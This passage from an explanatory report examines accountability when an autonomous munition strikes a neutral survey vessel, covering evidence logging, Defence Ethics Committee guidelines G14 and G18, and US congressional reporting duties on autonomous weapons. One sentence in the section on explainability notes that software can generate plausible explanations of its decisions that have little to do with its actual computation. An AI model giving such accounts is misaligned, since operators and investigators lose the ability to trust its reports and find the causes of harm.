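Suppose the ship hit at 10:52 was a neutral survey vessel. The Defence Ethics Committee warns that investigators may struggle to identify the causes of an incident when a weapon contains a lot of technology and automates many decisions. The committee considers it vital that the armed forces can find those causes and draw operational, human and technical conclusions from them. It also wants a map of everyone involved and their responsibilities, drawn up without predicting what a court might decide. If the map were made before the launch, people could not change it afterwards to leave themselves out.

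| Possible cause | Evidence that would show it | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The vessel's radar really emits the named signal | Radar measurements and the written framework | The commander and the staff who chose the target description |
| The software mistook another signal for the named one | The same measurements, run again through the same version of the software | The manufacturer and the officials who certified the weapon |
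| The operator received a warning and did nothing | The console's log | The operator, and those who set the workload and training |
| A stop order never reached the munition | The console's log and the munition's last report on its receiver | Depends on whether the cause was jamming, a fault or the design |

If a log holds only the software's outputs, such as "match, 97%", investigators cannot tell whether the target description was wrong or the software matched an object to it wrongly. To find out, they need the measurements that went into the software and an exact copy of the version that was running.

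Even those may not explain the mistake. The patrol's software compares a signal with a stored description, so engineers can see which values agreed. With a neural network trained on pictures of ships, they might reproduce the error and still not know what caused it. They could remove a mast from the picture, for example, and see whether the classification changes, but this would explain the error only partly. De Boisboissel wants autonomous systems that can explain their decisions to operators. Such explanations would help if they described the actual computation, but software can also generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with it.

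The Committee's guideline G18 calls for clearly defined qualification processes before a weapon enters service. These are formal tests that the weapon's critical functions must pass, and they should make it possible to investigate an incident afterwards. On a strict reading, a munition that leaves no usable evidence shouldn't qualify, however accurate it is. G18 also requires that operational feedback be "systematically taken into account".

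Under Guideline G14, this feedback must reach all operational spheres and the competent technical and legal authorities. In the opinion's summary, the armed forces must ensure that feedback is "provided", while in the main text it is "escalated", which makes it clearer that the information has to go up the chain of command as well as sideways. The Committee wants this feedback because these weapons keep gaining new features, so the doctrine for using them needs regular review.

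G14 also matters to Miller's argument that an unforeseeable failure can happen only once, because commanders have then been warned. The patrol's commander knows about the survey vessel, but the captain of another ship who launches the same model of munition the next morning has been warned only if the report has arrived. G14 sets no deadline for reporting. When many ships share the same software, a report within hours would be more useful than a thorough review six months later.

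### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Reports sent up a chain of command can stay secret from everyone outside it. American law therefore requires the Pentagon to give Congress's defence committees some information about autonomous weapons.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* traces the oldest currentduty, to report changes in policy, to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, which Congress passed in 2023. Section 251 requires the secretary of defense to notify the committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, describe it and explain the reasons. The White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026. An update issued on that day would have required notice by 3 October. It is unclear whether the Pentagon sent a notice.

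Section 251 covers only the directive, so it didn't require a notice about the Pentagon's April 2026 revisions to its targeting doctrine, which is a separate document. A Joint Staff spokesperson nevertheless called the revisions "significant". According to NDTV, the latest public version of the doctrine dates from 2018.

Section 1066 of the act for fiscal year 2025, *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, requires the secretary to list each year the weapons that senior officials have approved under the directive, those that received a waiver, those under review and those that failed to get approval. The lists of approvals and waivers must include dates. The first report was due by 31 December 2025 and the second by 31 December 2026, and the requirement ends on 31 December 2029. The reports must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

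These lists would show which weapons have gone through review and with what result, a subject on which DefenseScoop (2024) describes Pentagon officials as publicly "tight-lipped". According to Just Security, Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon. The annual report should show whether the project has reached the review stage. But the first report does not seem to have been published, and it is unclear whether the committees received it. Section 1066 doesn't require anyone to publish the report, even if it is unclassified.

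The section also has gaps. The approvals listed need not include weapons exempt from senior review, so the sea patrol's munitions could be missing if the Pentagon classed them as semi-autonomous. The report is supposed to cover deployment as well as approval, but none of the four lists covers where the armed forces have used a weapon or what it hit, so Congress could receive all four complete lists and learn nothing about the survey vessel.

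Section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, became law on 18 December 2025 and added *10 USC 130g* (2025) to the permanent code. The secretary must now notify the committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver should last. Under the annual report alone, the committees might not have learned of a waiver issued in January until the end of December. Section 1061 also extends the annual report to legal reviews, so the report must now include weapons that failed one. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued any waivers since section 1061 became law.

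Senator Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require a further report, including a summary of autonomous weapons in development or in the field, within a year of enactment and then every six months for the following five years. It would also require the Pentagon's testing director to publish standards for testing the AI in these weapons, including how well people and machines perform together. The Senate committee used substantial parts of the bill in its draft defence act. The House committee's version is less detailed and, the Arms Control Association reports, leaves many of the same issues for the Pentagon to address when it updates its directive.
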